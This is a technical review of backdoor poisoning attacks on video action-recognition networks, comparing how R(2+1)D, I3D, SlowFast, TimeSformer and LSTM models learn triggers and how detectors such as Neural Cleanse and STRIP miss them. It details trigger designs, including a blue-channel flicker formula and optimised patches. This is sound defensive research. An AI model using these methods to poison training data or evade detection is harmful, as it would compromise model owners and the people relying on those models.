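R(2+1)D had the lowest clean accuracy of the four networks, at 77.4%. SlowFast, the second least accurate, was the only other network to exceed 90% ASR at 5% poisoning, while S3D, the most accurate, needed the most altered components. If networks that recognise actions poorly rely more on the trigger, that would explain this pattern and why R(2+1)D learned the backdoor before the actions. With only four networks, the match could be a coincidence, but low accuracy explains the results about as well as architecture does.

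Factorised convolution cannot be the whole explanation, because S3D also splits its convolutions into a spatial and a temporal step but was still the hardest of the four networks to attack in the component test. R(2+1)D and S3D differ in other ways, including the image network each builds on and the extra channels R(2+1)D adds between the two steps.

Comparing S3D with I3D is a better test of factorisation, since Xie and colleagues made S3D by splitting I3D's filters. With the Fourier trigger, S3D's ASR is 0.4 points lower than I3D's on UCF-101 and 5.4 points higher on HMDB-51. With the wavelet trigger, the two models have equal ASRs on UCF-101, and I3D's is 0.6 points higher on HMDB-51. Factorisation has no consistent effect in these figures, but all of them come from the 20% poisoning rate, where differences are hard to detect.

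The sign-language dataset, GSL, could help separate the effect of clean accuracy from that of architecture. The clean R(2+1)D scored 95.6% on GSL, the highest of the four networks, and all four were within 1.4 points of one another. Li and colleagues attacked GSL only at 20%, where every ASR was at least 99.5%. If R(2+1)D still learned the backdoor well ahead of the others at 1%, poor clean accuracy could not be the reason. If its lead disappeared, the UCF-101 result would probably reflect a training procedure that suited R(2+1)D badly.

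R(2+1)D was also the easiest to fool in the test-time results of Plinskiy and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was low there too, so those results don't settle the question. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that R(2+1)D, trained as Li and colleagues trained it on UCF-101, needed the fewest poisoned videos to learn their Fourier trigger.

### TimeSformer and later work on video transformers

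TimeSformer learned the backdoor about as well as the 3D networks. On UCF-101, the Fourier trigger had an ASR of 97.8% with a clean accuracy of 93.2%, and the cosine trigger had an ASR of 99.9% with a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Attention across frames therefore does not prevent the attack. As with temporal shift, though, a test at one high poisoning rate shows little about how many altered videos the network needs to learn the backdoor.

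The comparison with the 3D networks is also loose because TimeSformer received 8 frames instead of 32 and was trained differently. Its trigger may not have been the same signal either, since time indices of 35 to 44 make even less sense for an 8-frame clip. But TimeSformer was more accurate than any of the 3D networks and still learned the backdoor, so the attack does not require low clean accuracy to work at 20%, though low accuracy may play a role at 1%.

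A more informative experiment would attack two versions of TimeSformer, one with divided attention and one with space-only attention, at low poisoning rates. Both could use the same frames and much the same training, so a difference in ASR would be fairly direct evidence that attention across time helps the network learn the trigger. If the space-only version learned the trigger equally well, the texture in single frames would be enough to learn it.

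The benchmark that Plinskiy and colleagues released in 2026 includes enough models for a broader comparison, but it covers only test-time attacks and has no backdoor results. Its 30 video classifiers include the transformers TimeSformer, MViTv2 and Video Swin, as well as VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes image classification as the most extensively studied target of backdoor research, partly because standard benchmarks make results easy to reproduce.

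Research on video backdoors also covers other tasks. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* lists earlier attacks on object detectors and on models that generate video from text. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker leaves a delivery rider in the early frames of a driving video and removes him from the later frames, which the model must predict. The model learns to predict a clear road whenever it detects the rider. This backdoor is more temporal than a texture that varies in strength, because it depends on a link between earlier and later frames. But the model outputs a predicted scene instead of an action label, so neither paper changes the result for TimeSformer.

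### A colour flicker on an LSTM network and on I3D

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, also used a time-varying trigger on networks with different designs. They attacked detectors that protect face recognition from impostors by classifying each video as either "live" (a person in front of the camera) or "rebroadcast" (a recording or picture of one). The attacker wants the detector to accept rebroadcast videos as live.

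The trigger changes only the blue channel, because human eyes are least sensitive to blue. In frame $j$, it multiplies all blue values by

$$(1-\Delta) + \Delta\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength and $T$ the period in frames. With $T=2$, the factor alternates between 1 and $1-2\Delta$. At the training strength of 0.07, every second frame has 14% less blue. At the strongest test setting, 0.3, it has 60% less.

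This trigger is close to the faint, uniform flicker that networks with early temporal filters should detect best, but it also lowers the average amount of blue by 7% at the training strength. A network could therefore learn the colour shift rather than the flicker. Multiplying by $1+\Delta\cos(\cdot)$ instead would have kept the average constant.

Guo and colleagues left all labels unchanged and altered only live videos. They compared a ResNet-18 followed by an LSTM with an I3D built on the Inception network, and gave both 50 frames per clip. The table shows the ASR when they altered 30% of the live class (123 videos, or about 8% of the training set). In one test they chose these videos at random. In another they chose the videos that were hardest for a separate network to classify, and in a third they also disturbed the ordinary features of those hardest videos.

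| Altered live videos | LSTM, test strength 0.07 | I3D, test strength 0.07 | LSTM, test strength 0.3 | I3D, test strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.22% | 14.41% | 4.90% | 91.55% |
| Hardest | 52.37% | 92.10% | 79.18% | 100% |
| Hardest, features disturbed | 63.38% | 94.24% | 99.35% | 99.94% |

I3D has the higher ASR in every row and in every other combination of strength and poisoning rate that Guo and colleagues tested on both networks. They conclude that a 3D network seems easier to backdoor than an LSTM network. The choice of videos is unlikely to explain the gap, because the separate network that picked the hardest videos was an image network with an LSTM, which should have favoured the attack on the LSTM detector.

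This comparison avoids a major weakness of the R(2+1)D result. Both clean detectors were about 99% accurate, so poor performance on the main task can't explain why I3D was more vulnerable. A general drift towards the "live" class can't explain it either. After the attack on the hardest videos, I3D's clean accuracy was 94.49%, or about 119 errors in 2,160 test videos. Even if all of these errors were rebroadcast videos misclassified as live, they would be only 7.4% of the 1,600 rebroadcast videos, far less than the 40-point gap in ASR at the training strength.

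The results at the strongest setting are harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues don't report how a clean I3D classifies videos with 60% less blue in every second frame. Such a strong change might make some rebroadcast videos look live even without poisoning, for instance by weakening a colour cast from the screen. This is less of a concern at the training strength, because the I3D trained with randomly chosen poisoned videos accepted only 14.41% of triggered videos. The flicker's effect on a clean network is probably no larger than that.

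The two detectors were trained differently. I3D started from Kinetics weights and used a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times the rate for the LSTM network. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, which could help a network learn a faint signal. Kinetics pretraining could also help, since it gives I3D temporal filters before training on poisoned data begins.

The LSTM network's final layers can compare odd frames with even ones directly, because they receive the LSTM's output for all 50 frames, with separate weights for each frame. They can therefore detect the flicker if ResNet-18 extracts different features from odd and even frames. At the strength used in training, however, the flicker is a small change in blue across the whole picture, which a network trained to distinguish live faces from recordings may not preserve. I3D's first layer spans several frames, so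 it can compare their blue values directly if pretraining on Kinetics or the poisoned training has given it suitable filters. Guo and colleagues did not test which of these steps caused the difference in results.

The choice of dataset had an effect of similar size. In another experiment on a different set of face videos, apparently with the LSTM network, randomly chosen videos produced an ASR of 59.74% at the strongest setting with 30% of the live class altered, compared with 4.90% in the table. An attack that seems to fail on LSTM networks can therefore work reasonably well on other data. I3D was consistently easier to attack on the first dataset, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on the second. They suggest further research on the difference between 3D and LSTM designs.

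## Poisoning without changed labels: I3D against a 2D network with an LSTM

Guo and colleagues found I3D easier to backdoor than an LSTM network when the attack changes no labels, but their detectors only had to separate two classes. Zhao and colleagues had tested the same two designs on action recognition in 2020. Their study is still a standard reference, and *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* cites it as its one example of a backdoor attack on video classification. Zhao and colleagues make a reasonable case that a clean-label attack can work on I3D, but their evidence for how the two networks compare is much weaker.

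### Why correct labels weaken the attack

Each training video changes the network's weights in proportion to how wrong the network is about it. For a video labelled as the target class $y^*$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score $z_{y^*}$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p - 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to $y^*$. Suppose the network already recognises makeup and gives an altered makeup video a probability of 0.95. The derivative is −0.05, so the video barely changes the weights. A cyclist relabelled as "Apply Eye Makeup" might start at 0.01, which gives −0.99, about 20 times as much.

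Early in training, $p$ is low for makeup videos too, so the trigger can gain some influence before the network has learned the action. But in the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the network still has to learn the action to classify the 71 unaltered makeup videos, and once it has, it can classify the 30 altered ones without using the trigger.

A second difficulty arises at test time. The attacker wants the model to classify a cycling video with the trigger as makeup, so the trigger has to outweigh the bicycle. In a changed-label attack, every poisoned training video contains that conflict, and the loss stays high until the trigger outweighs the original content. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only in makeup videos. The model can fit these without error while the trigger's effect is still weak, and training then stops strengthening it. If the trigger adds one point to the makeup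 score and the bicycle adds eight to the cycling score, the attack fails.

The brightness flicker that Bhalerao and colleagues used against rebroadcast detectors worked with changed labels. Guo and colleagues report that making it work with correct labels meant altering more than half of the live videos and strengthening the flicker until it was very visible. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, clean-label attacks usually need more elaborate optimisation, more knowledge of the victim's model, or data for training a stand-in.

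### A trigger fitted to I3D

Zhao and colleagues first tried Turner, Tsipras and Madry's clean-label image attack, which adds a fixed patch and disturbs the image's ordinary content. They altered 30% of the examples in the target class each time.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | ASR of the image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 32 × 32) | 10 | ResNet-50 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 32 × 32) | 100 | ResNet-50 | 43.7% |
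| Part of VOC2012 (images, 224 × 224) | 10 | ResNet-50 | 25.2% |
| Part of UCF-101 (video) | 10 | I3D | 47.2% |
| All of UCF-101 (video) | 101 | I3D | 1.1% |

The 1.1% success rate is weak evidence about the effect of 3D convolution. Zhao and colleagues present these figures as evidence that image attacks fail on video, but the last two rows point to a different cause. With ten classes, the attack did better on I3D than on ResNet-50 with pictures of the same resolution. It collapsed when the number of classes rose to 101, although the network was the same and each class still had about a hundred videos. The roughly 30 altered videos went from about 3% of the training set to 0.3%, and the trigger had to beat a hundred other classes instead of nine.

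Their own attack replaces the fixed patch with an optimised one. They take a clean model with the victim's architecture and adjust the patch's pixels until that model tends to classify videos from other classes as the target class. The patch has a different pattern in each frame. They also perturb the altered makeup videos slightly, so that the clean model either becomes less likely to classify them correctly or gives every class the same probability. The table shows what each part contributes on I3D, with UCF-101 first and HMDB-51 second.

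| Trigger | No disturbance | Away from own class | Equally unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 1.4% | 0.0 / 0.0% |
| Random pattern, different in each frame | 2.2 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 4.1% | 1.7 / 0.0% |
| Optimised pattern | 61.1 / 69.2% | 82.2 / 81.0% | 76.9 / 81.7% |

Most of the attack's success comes from the optimised patch. Disturbing the videos adds between 12 and 21 points to the ASR with this patch, but almost none with the others. The patch's variation over time doesn't explain its success, since the random patch also changes from frame to frame and I3D hardly learned it.

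The ASR depends a good deal on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with ten UCF-101 target classes, the ASR ranged from 70.2% for "Horse Race" to 91.3% for "Playing Dhol", with an average of about 82%. The older attack never exceeded 3.8%. A ten-point gap between two architectures tested only on "Apply Eye Makeup" could therefore disappear or reverse with another target class.

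### How much of the success comes from poisoning

The missing clean-model control matters especially here because the optimised patch may mislead the victim even without poisoning. The victim has the same architecture as the model the patch was made for, starts from the same Kinetics weights and trains on the same videos apart from 30, so the two models should end up similar. The horizontal axis of Zhao and colleagues' graph of ASR against poisoning rate starts at zero, but they don't state or discuss the ASR at that point.

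Signals of this kind can work without poisoning. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) optimised a uniform flicker to make clean networks misclassify videos, then tested it on networks it was not made for. These included R3D, which uses full 3D convolutions throughout, and MC3, which uses them only in its early layers. At 5% strength, a flicker optimised on MC3 changed R3D's prediction for 31.4% of videos, almost as many as the 34.3% for a flicker optimised on R3D itself. Transfer to R(2+1)D was weaker, at 12.3% and 14.9%, compared with 23.3% for its own flicker. These figures include every wrong answer, and making a network predict one chosen class is harder. But Zhao and colleagues were transferring from one I3D to another, which is much easier.

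Their results at different poisoning rates give some indirect evidence, but the results are not entirely consistent. They report that the ASR stays above 60% when they alter between 20% and 70% of the target class and falls steeply outside that range. A steep fall below 20% would mean that poisoning contributes a lot to the ASR. Elsewhere, however, they report an ASR of 68.1% at a rate that probably corresponds to ten altered videos, which is only 10% of the class. The two results conflict unless the set-ups differed, for instance in patch size. If ten videos are enough for 68.1%, the clean-model ASR could be high as well.

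The ASR on UCF-101 falls from 82.2% when 30% of the class is altered to 68.5% at 70% and nearly zero at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that without enough clean makeup videos, the network stops learning the features the patch imitates and learns more prominent ones instead. That seems plausible, and the new features could be the disturbance itself. When every makeup video in training has been disturbed, the network can recognise the class by that faint noise, which triggered test videos don't contain. Repeating the run at 100% without the disturbance would test this. The model's owner might not notice anything wrong, because makeup videos are only about 1.2% of the UCF-101 test set, so missing them all would barely change overall accuracy.

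A trigger that imitates nothing behaves differently. With the blue flicker of Guo and colleagues, the ASR on their LSTM detector kept rising as they altered more of the hardest live videos:

| Share of the live class altered | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at the training strength | 2.18% | 16.63% | 52.37% | 74.75% | 92.83% |

They stopped at 50%, so a fall beyond that point is possible. Still, the figures show that a 2D network with an LSTM can learn a plain, unoptimised trigger from correctly labelled videos. It needed far more poisoned videos than I3D did in the action experiments (about 13% of the whole training set for the last column), and its task had only two classes.

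### The frozen image network

Zhao and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 with an LSTM on top, using both UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They plot its curves next to I3D's and conclude that their patch is far more effective than the older attack on both networks. However, they give numerical video success rates only for I3D and draw no conclusion about which network is easier to attack. They don't name the network behind their range of 20% to 70%, so it is uncertain whether the LSTM network follows the same rise and fall.

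Any gap between the two sets of curves would be hard to interpret in any case, mainly because ResNet-50 was frozen. The LSTM network computes

$$f(x) = g\bigl(\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_n)\bigr),$$

where $\varphi$ is the frozen ResNet-50 and $g$ is the LSTM with its classifier. A patch changes the vector for frame $t$ by

$$d_t = \varphi(\tilde{x}_t) - \varphi(x_t).$$

Poisoned training can change how $g$ responds to $d_t$, but it cannot change $d_t$.

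That could protect the network. A patch 20 pixels wide covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 frame. ResNet-50's last layers divide the frame into 7 × 7 positions, each 32 pixels wide, and then usually average over all 49. A patch in the corner sits inside one position, although neighbouring positions also respond to it somewhat. If $d_t$ is small or varies a lot between videos, the LSTM has little to learn from. An I3D whose filters are all trainable can develop a stronger response to the patch during training.

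Freezing could just as well help the attacker. ResNet-50's weights are identical in the attacker's clean model and the victim's, so a patch that produces a useful $d_t$ in one produces the same $d_t$ in the other. Only the victim's LSTM has to respond similarly to the attacker's. With I3D, every layer can change during training, so a finely tuned patch may lose some of its effect. Nobody has measured these opposing effects here, so even the direction of the bias is unknown.

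Each network also had its own patch, so a higher ASR for I3D could simply mean that its patch was better optimised. The two networks also differ in accuracy. On HMDB-51, the clean LSTM network scored 45.3%, against 63.4% for I3D.

Four training runs with the same unoptimised trigger, using I3D and the LSTM network each once with frozen features and once fully trainable, would largely separate the effect of architecture from the effect of freezing. Unoptimised patches fail on the full UCF-101, so a ten-class subset would suit these runs better. For now, the best evidence that an LSTM network is harder to backdoor than I3D is the flicker comparison by Guo and colleagues, who mention no frozen layers.

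### Frozen 3D networks

A later clean-label attack instead targets 3D networks with nearly all their weights frozen. In *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Xie, Yan and Hong (2022) attacked I3D and C3D, an older network that also uses full 3D convolutions. They pretrained both on Kinetics, then trained only the last layer and a simple classifier on UCF-101 or HMDB-51.

The trigger is a small, unoptimised patch of Perlin noise, a smooth texture from computer graphics, that changes gradually over 16 frames. The training videos don't contain the patch. The attacker optimises tiny changes to some training videos of the target class so that, in the network's feature space, a weighted average of them lies close to triggered videos from another class. The classifier then learns to assign that region of feature space, where triggered test videos also lie, to the target class.

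With 20% of the target class altered (about 0.2% of the training set), the ASR across nine pairs of UCF-101 classes averaged 91.5% on C3D (range 86.2% to 96.2%) and 90.2% on I3D (range 86.7% to 93.1%). C3D has the higher ASR for five pairs and I3D for four, so the two networks look equally vulnerable. Each ASR is measured on the test videos of a single source class, about 26 videos (a fifth of the class), so gaps of a few points mean very little.

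These results show that freezing a video network does not by itself protect it, at least when the attacker knows which network it is. Freezing probably helps this attack, because the altered makeup videos lie near the triggered videos in feature space only while the features stay fixed, and training the whole network could move them apart again. Guo and colleagues criticise the frozen set-up as unrealistic for an attacker who doesn't control training. Many developers do train only a classifier on top of a public network, so the assumption is sometimes realistic, but the success rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for a fully trained I3D.

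Xie, Yan and Hong also claim a clear advantage over Zhao and colleagues, with ASRs of 89.5% to 96.5% against 70.2% to 91.3%. That comparison appears to rest on a mistake. Nine of the ten figures they list for the older attack exactly match those Zhao and colleagues published for nine different target classes, but Xie, Yan and Hong present these classes as the sources, with "Apply Eye Makeup" as the target throughout. For example, Zhao and colleagues gave 76.2% as the rate at which videos of all other actions were classified as "Biking", while Xie, Yan and Hong report it as the rate at which "Biking" videos were classified as "Apply Eye Makeup".

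### Does a trigger made on one network work on another?

An attacker often doesn't know the victim's architecture and has to prepare the poisoned videos on a substitute model. Xie, Yan and Hong tested this by making the poisoned videos on C3D and training I3D on them, and vice versa. On UCF-101 they report an ASR of 50.5% for their own attack and 8.6% for Zhao and colleagues' attack. Neither of the two older attacks they tested exceeded 12%. These figures must come from their own runs, since Zhao and colleagues published no such test.

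C3D and I3D both use full 3D convolutions, so a difference between 2D and 3D networks cannot explain the low figure. It suggests that the optimised patch is fitted to the details of one network. On UCF-101, an unoptimised patch achieves at most 2.2%, a patch optimised on a different 3D network achieves 8.6%, and a patch optimised on a clean copy of the victim achieves 82.2%. If the 30 altered videos had simply taught I3D to link a patch with makeup, the patch's origin should matter much less.

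This makes it more likely that much of the 82.2% would remain without poisoning, but doesn't prove it. A patch tuned to I3D's filters is also a stronger signal for I3D, so it is easier to learn from a few examples. The middle figure comes from another group's version of the attack and from victims with frozen features, which could not adapt to an unfamiliar patch. Testing a separately trained, clean I3D on videos with the optimised patch would show how much the poisoning adds.

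Image research suggests that transfer depends on which part of the attack relies on the stand-in. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) prepared the attack by Turner and colleagues on one image network, VGG-16, and trained other networks on the poisoned images. The attack transferred poorly, which the paper attributes to the disturbance added to the images, because a disturbance that confuses one network may not affect another. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which studies spoken commands, calls this kind of transfer a crucial assumption of clean-label attacks. It therefore gave its attacker the victim's architecture and training recipe and withheld only the random seed, which is even more than Zhao and colleagues allowed.

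A stand-in model is less of a problem when it only selects which examples to alter. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) used a ResNet-50 to choose 500 training images and then attacked transformers. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a BadNet patch was 11.26% with randomly chosen images and 47.20% with the selected ones. But on a dataset of traffic signs, with another transformer, the ASR of the same patch rose only from 6.66% to 7.49%, while that of Blend rose from 26.90% to 54.66%.

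Guo and colleagues' video results fit this. They used an LSTM network to pick the hardest live videos, and the choice also worked very well on I3D. Also perturbing those videos added little, but there was little room for improvement. Videos that are hard for one network are probably hard for many, but a pattern optimised on one network exploits quirks that another may not share.

Even optimised triggers can transfer well between architectures. *LADDER* (2024) searched for triggers with an evolutionary algorithm and tested them on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, an Inception-style network and a transformer. The ASR stayed high whenever the victim network differed from the one used to find the trigger, and using the same network for both did not always give the best result. However, CIFAR-10 is a far easier setting than UCF-101. The attack by Turner and colleagues had an ASR of 78.2%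 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on UCF-101.

Plain triggers fail with 101 classes, so a researcher comparing architectures needs an optimised one. The researcher could optimise it on a separate network, then use it unchanged on I3D, TSM and an LSTM network. The success rates would probably be much lower than 82.2%, so differences between the networks could show.

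## Detecting a backdoor in 2D and 3D video models

A backdoor that works on every architecture might still be easier to find in some of them. Some detection methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. Others test each incoming video, or inspect the features that the network computes for its training videos. The main studies tested such methods only on 3D networks. Li and colleagues used SlowFast, Zhao and colleagues used I3D, and Hammoud and colleagues probably also used I3D, their default network. None of them reports a detection result for TSM or an LSTM network. Guo and colleagues attacked both I3D and an LSTM network but ran no detector on either.

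### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. In a clean model, it should take a large change to make cycling, diving and violin videos all look like "Apply Eye Makeup". In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough. The defender needs the model and some clean videos, but not the training set. For each class $c$, an optimiser looks for the mask $m$ and pattern $t$ that minimise

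$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,t),\,c\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for class $c$. The second penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The defender then checks whether one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest. In the version that Li and colleagues used, $a_c$ is 1 divided by the size of the trigger for class $c$, and the anomaly index is

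$$\frac{|a_c - \operatorname{med}(a)|}{\operatorname{med}_k |a_k - \operatorname{med}(a)|},$$

where med is the median over classes. An index above 2 marks the class as a probable target. Suppose nine ordinary classes need triggers of 8,000 to 12,000 pixels, in even steps, and the target class needs 400. The target's index is about 180. If it needed 5,000 pixels, its index would be about 7. The index grows very quickly for small triggers, so an index of 200 doesn't mean a backdoor is twice as obvious as one with an index of 100.

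Two related methods, PT-RED and TABOR, also reconstruct a trigger for each class and look for an outlier. PT-RED searches for a small signal to add to the picture instead of a patch that replaces part of it. TABOR penalises scattered or oversized triggers. The table gives the index of the true target class for a SlowFast model trained on UCF-101 with 20% of the whole training set poisoned.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
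|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blend | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| SIG | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| WaNet | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Fourier | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED detect all five frame-wise triggers but miss the Fourier trigger, which is spread over time. TABOR gives FTrojan a score of 1.9, below Li and colleagues' detection threshold of 2, although they write that every method detects every attack except their own.

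They attribute the Fourier trigger's success to its spread across the whole video. But Blend, SIG and WaNet also alter most of the picture in every frame, and Neural Cleanse gives all three an index above 160. Neural Cleanse only has to find some small pattern that activates the backdoor, even if it isn't the attacker's trigger, and for SIG a few stripes in one corner might be enough.

Neural Cleanse may also miss the Fourier trigger because it is faint. Li and colleagues measured visibility by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes. In the most altered part of the frame, the ratio is 47.4 for FTrojan and 41.6 for the Fourier trigger, compared with 20 to 36 for the others. These two triggers have the lowest Neural Cleanse indices. But faintness can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse flags FTrojan, which is even fainter. Testing a trigger that is spread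 over time but as visible as SIG would show how much the spread helps a trigger avoid detection.

The table also doesn't report false alarms. It gives the index only for the true target class and has no figures for a clean SlowFast. A defender doesn't know the target, so *Temporal Poisoning*, the 2026 study of spiking networks, reports the highest index over all classes. In one of its runs, a class other than the target had the highest index, and that index exceeded the threshold.

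Neural Cleanse missed Zhao and colleagues' optimised patch on I3D, giving an index below 2. They explain that the reconstructed triggers affect the network's deep features much as their patch does, so the target class doesn't stand out. This seems plausible, because an optimiser can usually find some pattern that pushes a clean network towards any given class. But their patch was already such a pattern before they poisoned any data. They don't report its success rate on a clean I3D, so it is unclear whether Neural Cleanse missed a strong backdoor or the poisoning added only a weak one.

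### How large the search is

Hammoud and colleagues considered Neural Cleanse and TABOR too costly for video and ran neither. A colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. If the reconstructed pattern can differ in every frame, the number of values grows with the clip:

| Frames in the clip | Values in the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 |
| 8 | 1,204,224 |
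| 32 | 4,816,896 |
| 64 | 9,633,792 |

The mask adds values too, also in proportion to the number of frames if it can change over time. These numbers don't depend on whether the network's kernels are 2D or 3D. The search for TSM on 32 frames is the same size as for I3D on 32 frames, and four times as large as for I3D on 8. The network's design does affect how long each step takes, because every step runs a batch of clips forwards and backwards through the network.

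The defender also has to repeat the search for every class. *Temporal Poisoning* uses 1,000 steps per class, so searching all 101 classes of UCF-101 takes 101,000 steps. Li and colleagues saved about 90% of this work by scanning only the first ten classes, which included the true target, but a real defender wouldn't know which ten to pick.

Assuming that the trigger is the same in every frame reduces the pattern to 150,528 values at any clip length. Searching over one frame should lose little for a network that averages separate frame scores, because it can only have learned to respond to something within single frames. But TSM, 3D networks and networks with attention across time can learn a trigger that exists only in the relation between frames, which a constant pattern cannot represent.

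*Temporal Poisoning* shows this limitation in practice, using triggers that change only the timing of events. When Neural Cleanse searched for a pattern that stays constant over time, it never gave any class of the convolutional networks an average index above 0.47. A second version, which searched for one multiplier for each of 16 time steps, recovered a concentrated burst on all six combinations of network and dataset. *Temporal Poisoning* presents this version as a diagnostic but does not develop it into a test that flags a class.

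An equivalent search on a 32-frame video would have 32 multipliers, or 96 with separate ones for each colour. It could represent the blue flicker of Guo and colleagues exactly, but could not represent any texture. For the Fourier trigger of Li and colleagues, a defender could search for two textures, each with its own strength in every frame. That takes $2 \times (150{,}528 + 32) = 301{,}120$ values, a sixteenth as many as in the full search, and approximates the trigger well. But the defender would have to guess this structure in advance.

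The discrete Fourier transform of a clip has exactly as many coefficients as the clip has pixel values, so searching all of them is no larger a problem than searching the pixels. Li and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they argue that even a defender who knew about the Fourier transform would face an infinite range of possible frequencies. Their objection to UNICORN, a method that must also discover which transform the attacker used, is stronger. They judged that it required too much computation for video and did not run it.

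### Blending suspicious videos with clean ones

STRIP tests individual videos while the model is in use. The defender mixes a suspicious video $x$ with many clean videos $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and measures how uncertain the predictions are. For an equal mix, the average entropy is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_c p_c(b_j)\log p_c(b_j), \qquad b_j = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}z_j,$$

where $p_c(b_j)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. A cycling video mixed with violin, diving and golf videos should produce varied, uncertain predictions. If the video contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting makeup whatever the other video shows, and the entropy stays low.

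STRIP uses only the model's outputs, so it runs unchanged on any architecture, but it can be slow. Checking one video would take 3,000 passes through the network with 100 mixes per video, as in *Temporal Poisoning*, and predictions averaged over 30 views per mix, as in SlowFast's testing.

For SlowFast, Li and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 15% of clean videos. At that threshold, STRIP caught 98.8% of videos with the SIG trigger, 96.8% with Blend and 93.5% with BadNet, but only 25.7% with the Fourier trigger, 24.9% with FTrojan and 24.5% with WaNet. Flagging 15% of videos at random would catch 15% of those with a trigger. In a stream of 10,000 videos of which ten contain a trigger, the defender would get about 1,500 false alarms and catch nine or ten of the ten if the trigger were BadNet, but only two or three if it were the Fourier trigger.

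The backdoors were effective despite the low rates, with an ASR of 97.9% for the Fourier trigger and 95.3% for WaNet. Mixing halves the trigger's contrast, which leaves a white square obvious but may make a faint texture disappear. It also overlays WaNet's warped picture with an unwarped one.

A trigger in the relation between frames is even more fragile. Frame lag repeats frame $x_t$, so the difference between the two copies is zero. After mixing with a clean video, it becomes

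$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_t - x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{t+1} - z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{t+1} - z_t),$$

which is ordinary motion. The mixed clip no longer contains the freeze, so a network that had learned to detect it would have nothing to respond to. This fits the results of Hammoud and colleagues, who found that the entropies for their natural triggers, such as frame lag, were much like those for clean videos. In *Temporal Poisoning*, STRIP caught at most 8% of triggered recordings at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and usually no more than 2%, even when the mixing preserved the timing of both recordings.

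The two action-recognition studies report different results for FTrojan. Hammoud and colleagues found that its entropy revealed it on I3D, whereas Li and colleagues found that STRIP caught only a quarter of FTrojan videos on SlowFast. The backdoors differed in strength, with an ASR of 99.34% on I3D and 83.4% on SlowFast, so these results don't establish that I3D's backdoors are easier to detect. A trigger that sometimes fails at full strength will fail more often at half strength. The results are also hard to compare because Hammoud and colleagues give distributions of entropy, not a detection rate at a fixed threshold.

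### Inspecting features from the training set

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for finding poisoned training videos. Both run every training video with a given label through the poisoned network and record the features the network computes just before its final layer. A defender who receives a finished model from an outside trainer may never have access to the poisoned videos, and then can't use either method to filter them out.

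Activation clustering compresses each feature vector to about ten numbers and divides the videos into two clusters. The silhouette score then measures how distinct the clusters are. For one video with average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the other, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Li and colleagues treated the smaller cluster as poisoned if the average score was above 0.1.

Spectral signatures instead looks for the direction in which the features vary most. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of video $i$, $\bar{h}$ the average over the class and $u$ that direction, each video's score is

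$$s_i = \bigl((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot u\bigr)^2 .$$

The defender removes the videos with the highest scores and trains the network again.

The network's design determines at which stage these features lose their time dimension. TSN and TSM compute features for each frame and average the class scores at the end, so a defender can inspect every frame separately. I3D and SlowFast average over time before the final layer, so the defender would have to take features from before that step. This averaging matters most for a trigger in a single frame, because if the trigger shifts that frame's features by $d$, the average over $n$ frames shifts by only $d/n$.

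Averaging features over time doesn't necessarily hide a temporal trigger, because earlier layers may already have turned the change over time into a feature. *Temporal Poisoning* applied spectral signatures to time-averaged features and found every recording that contained its most concentrated trigger on two of the three convolutional networks.

Spectral signatures worked very well on I3D against Zhao and colleagues' attack. The filter removed 30 of the target class's 101 videos each time.

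| What the attacker added | Poisoned videos removed | Clean videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch and disturbance | 28 of 30 | 2 of 71 |
| Optimised patch only | 29 of 30 | 1 of 71 |
| Disturbance only | 12 of 30 | 18 of 71 |

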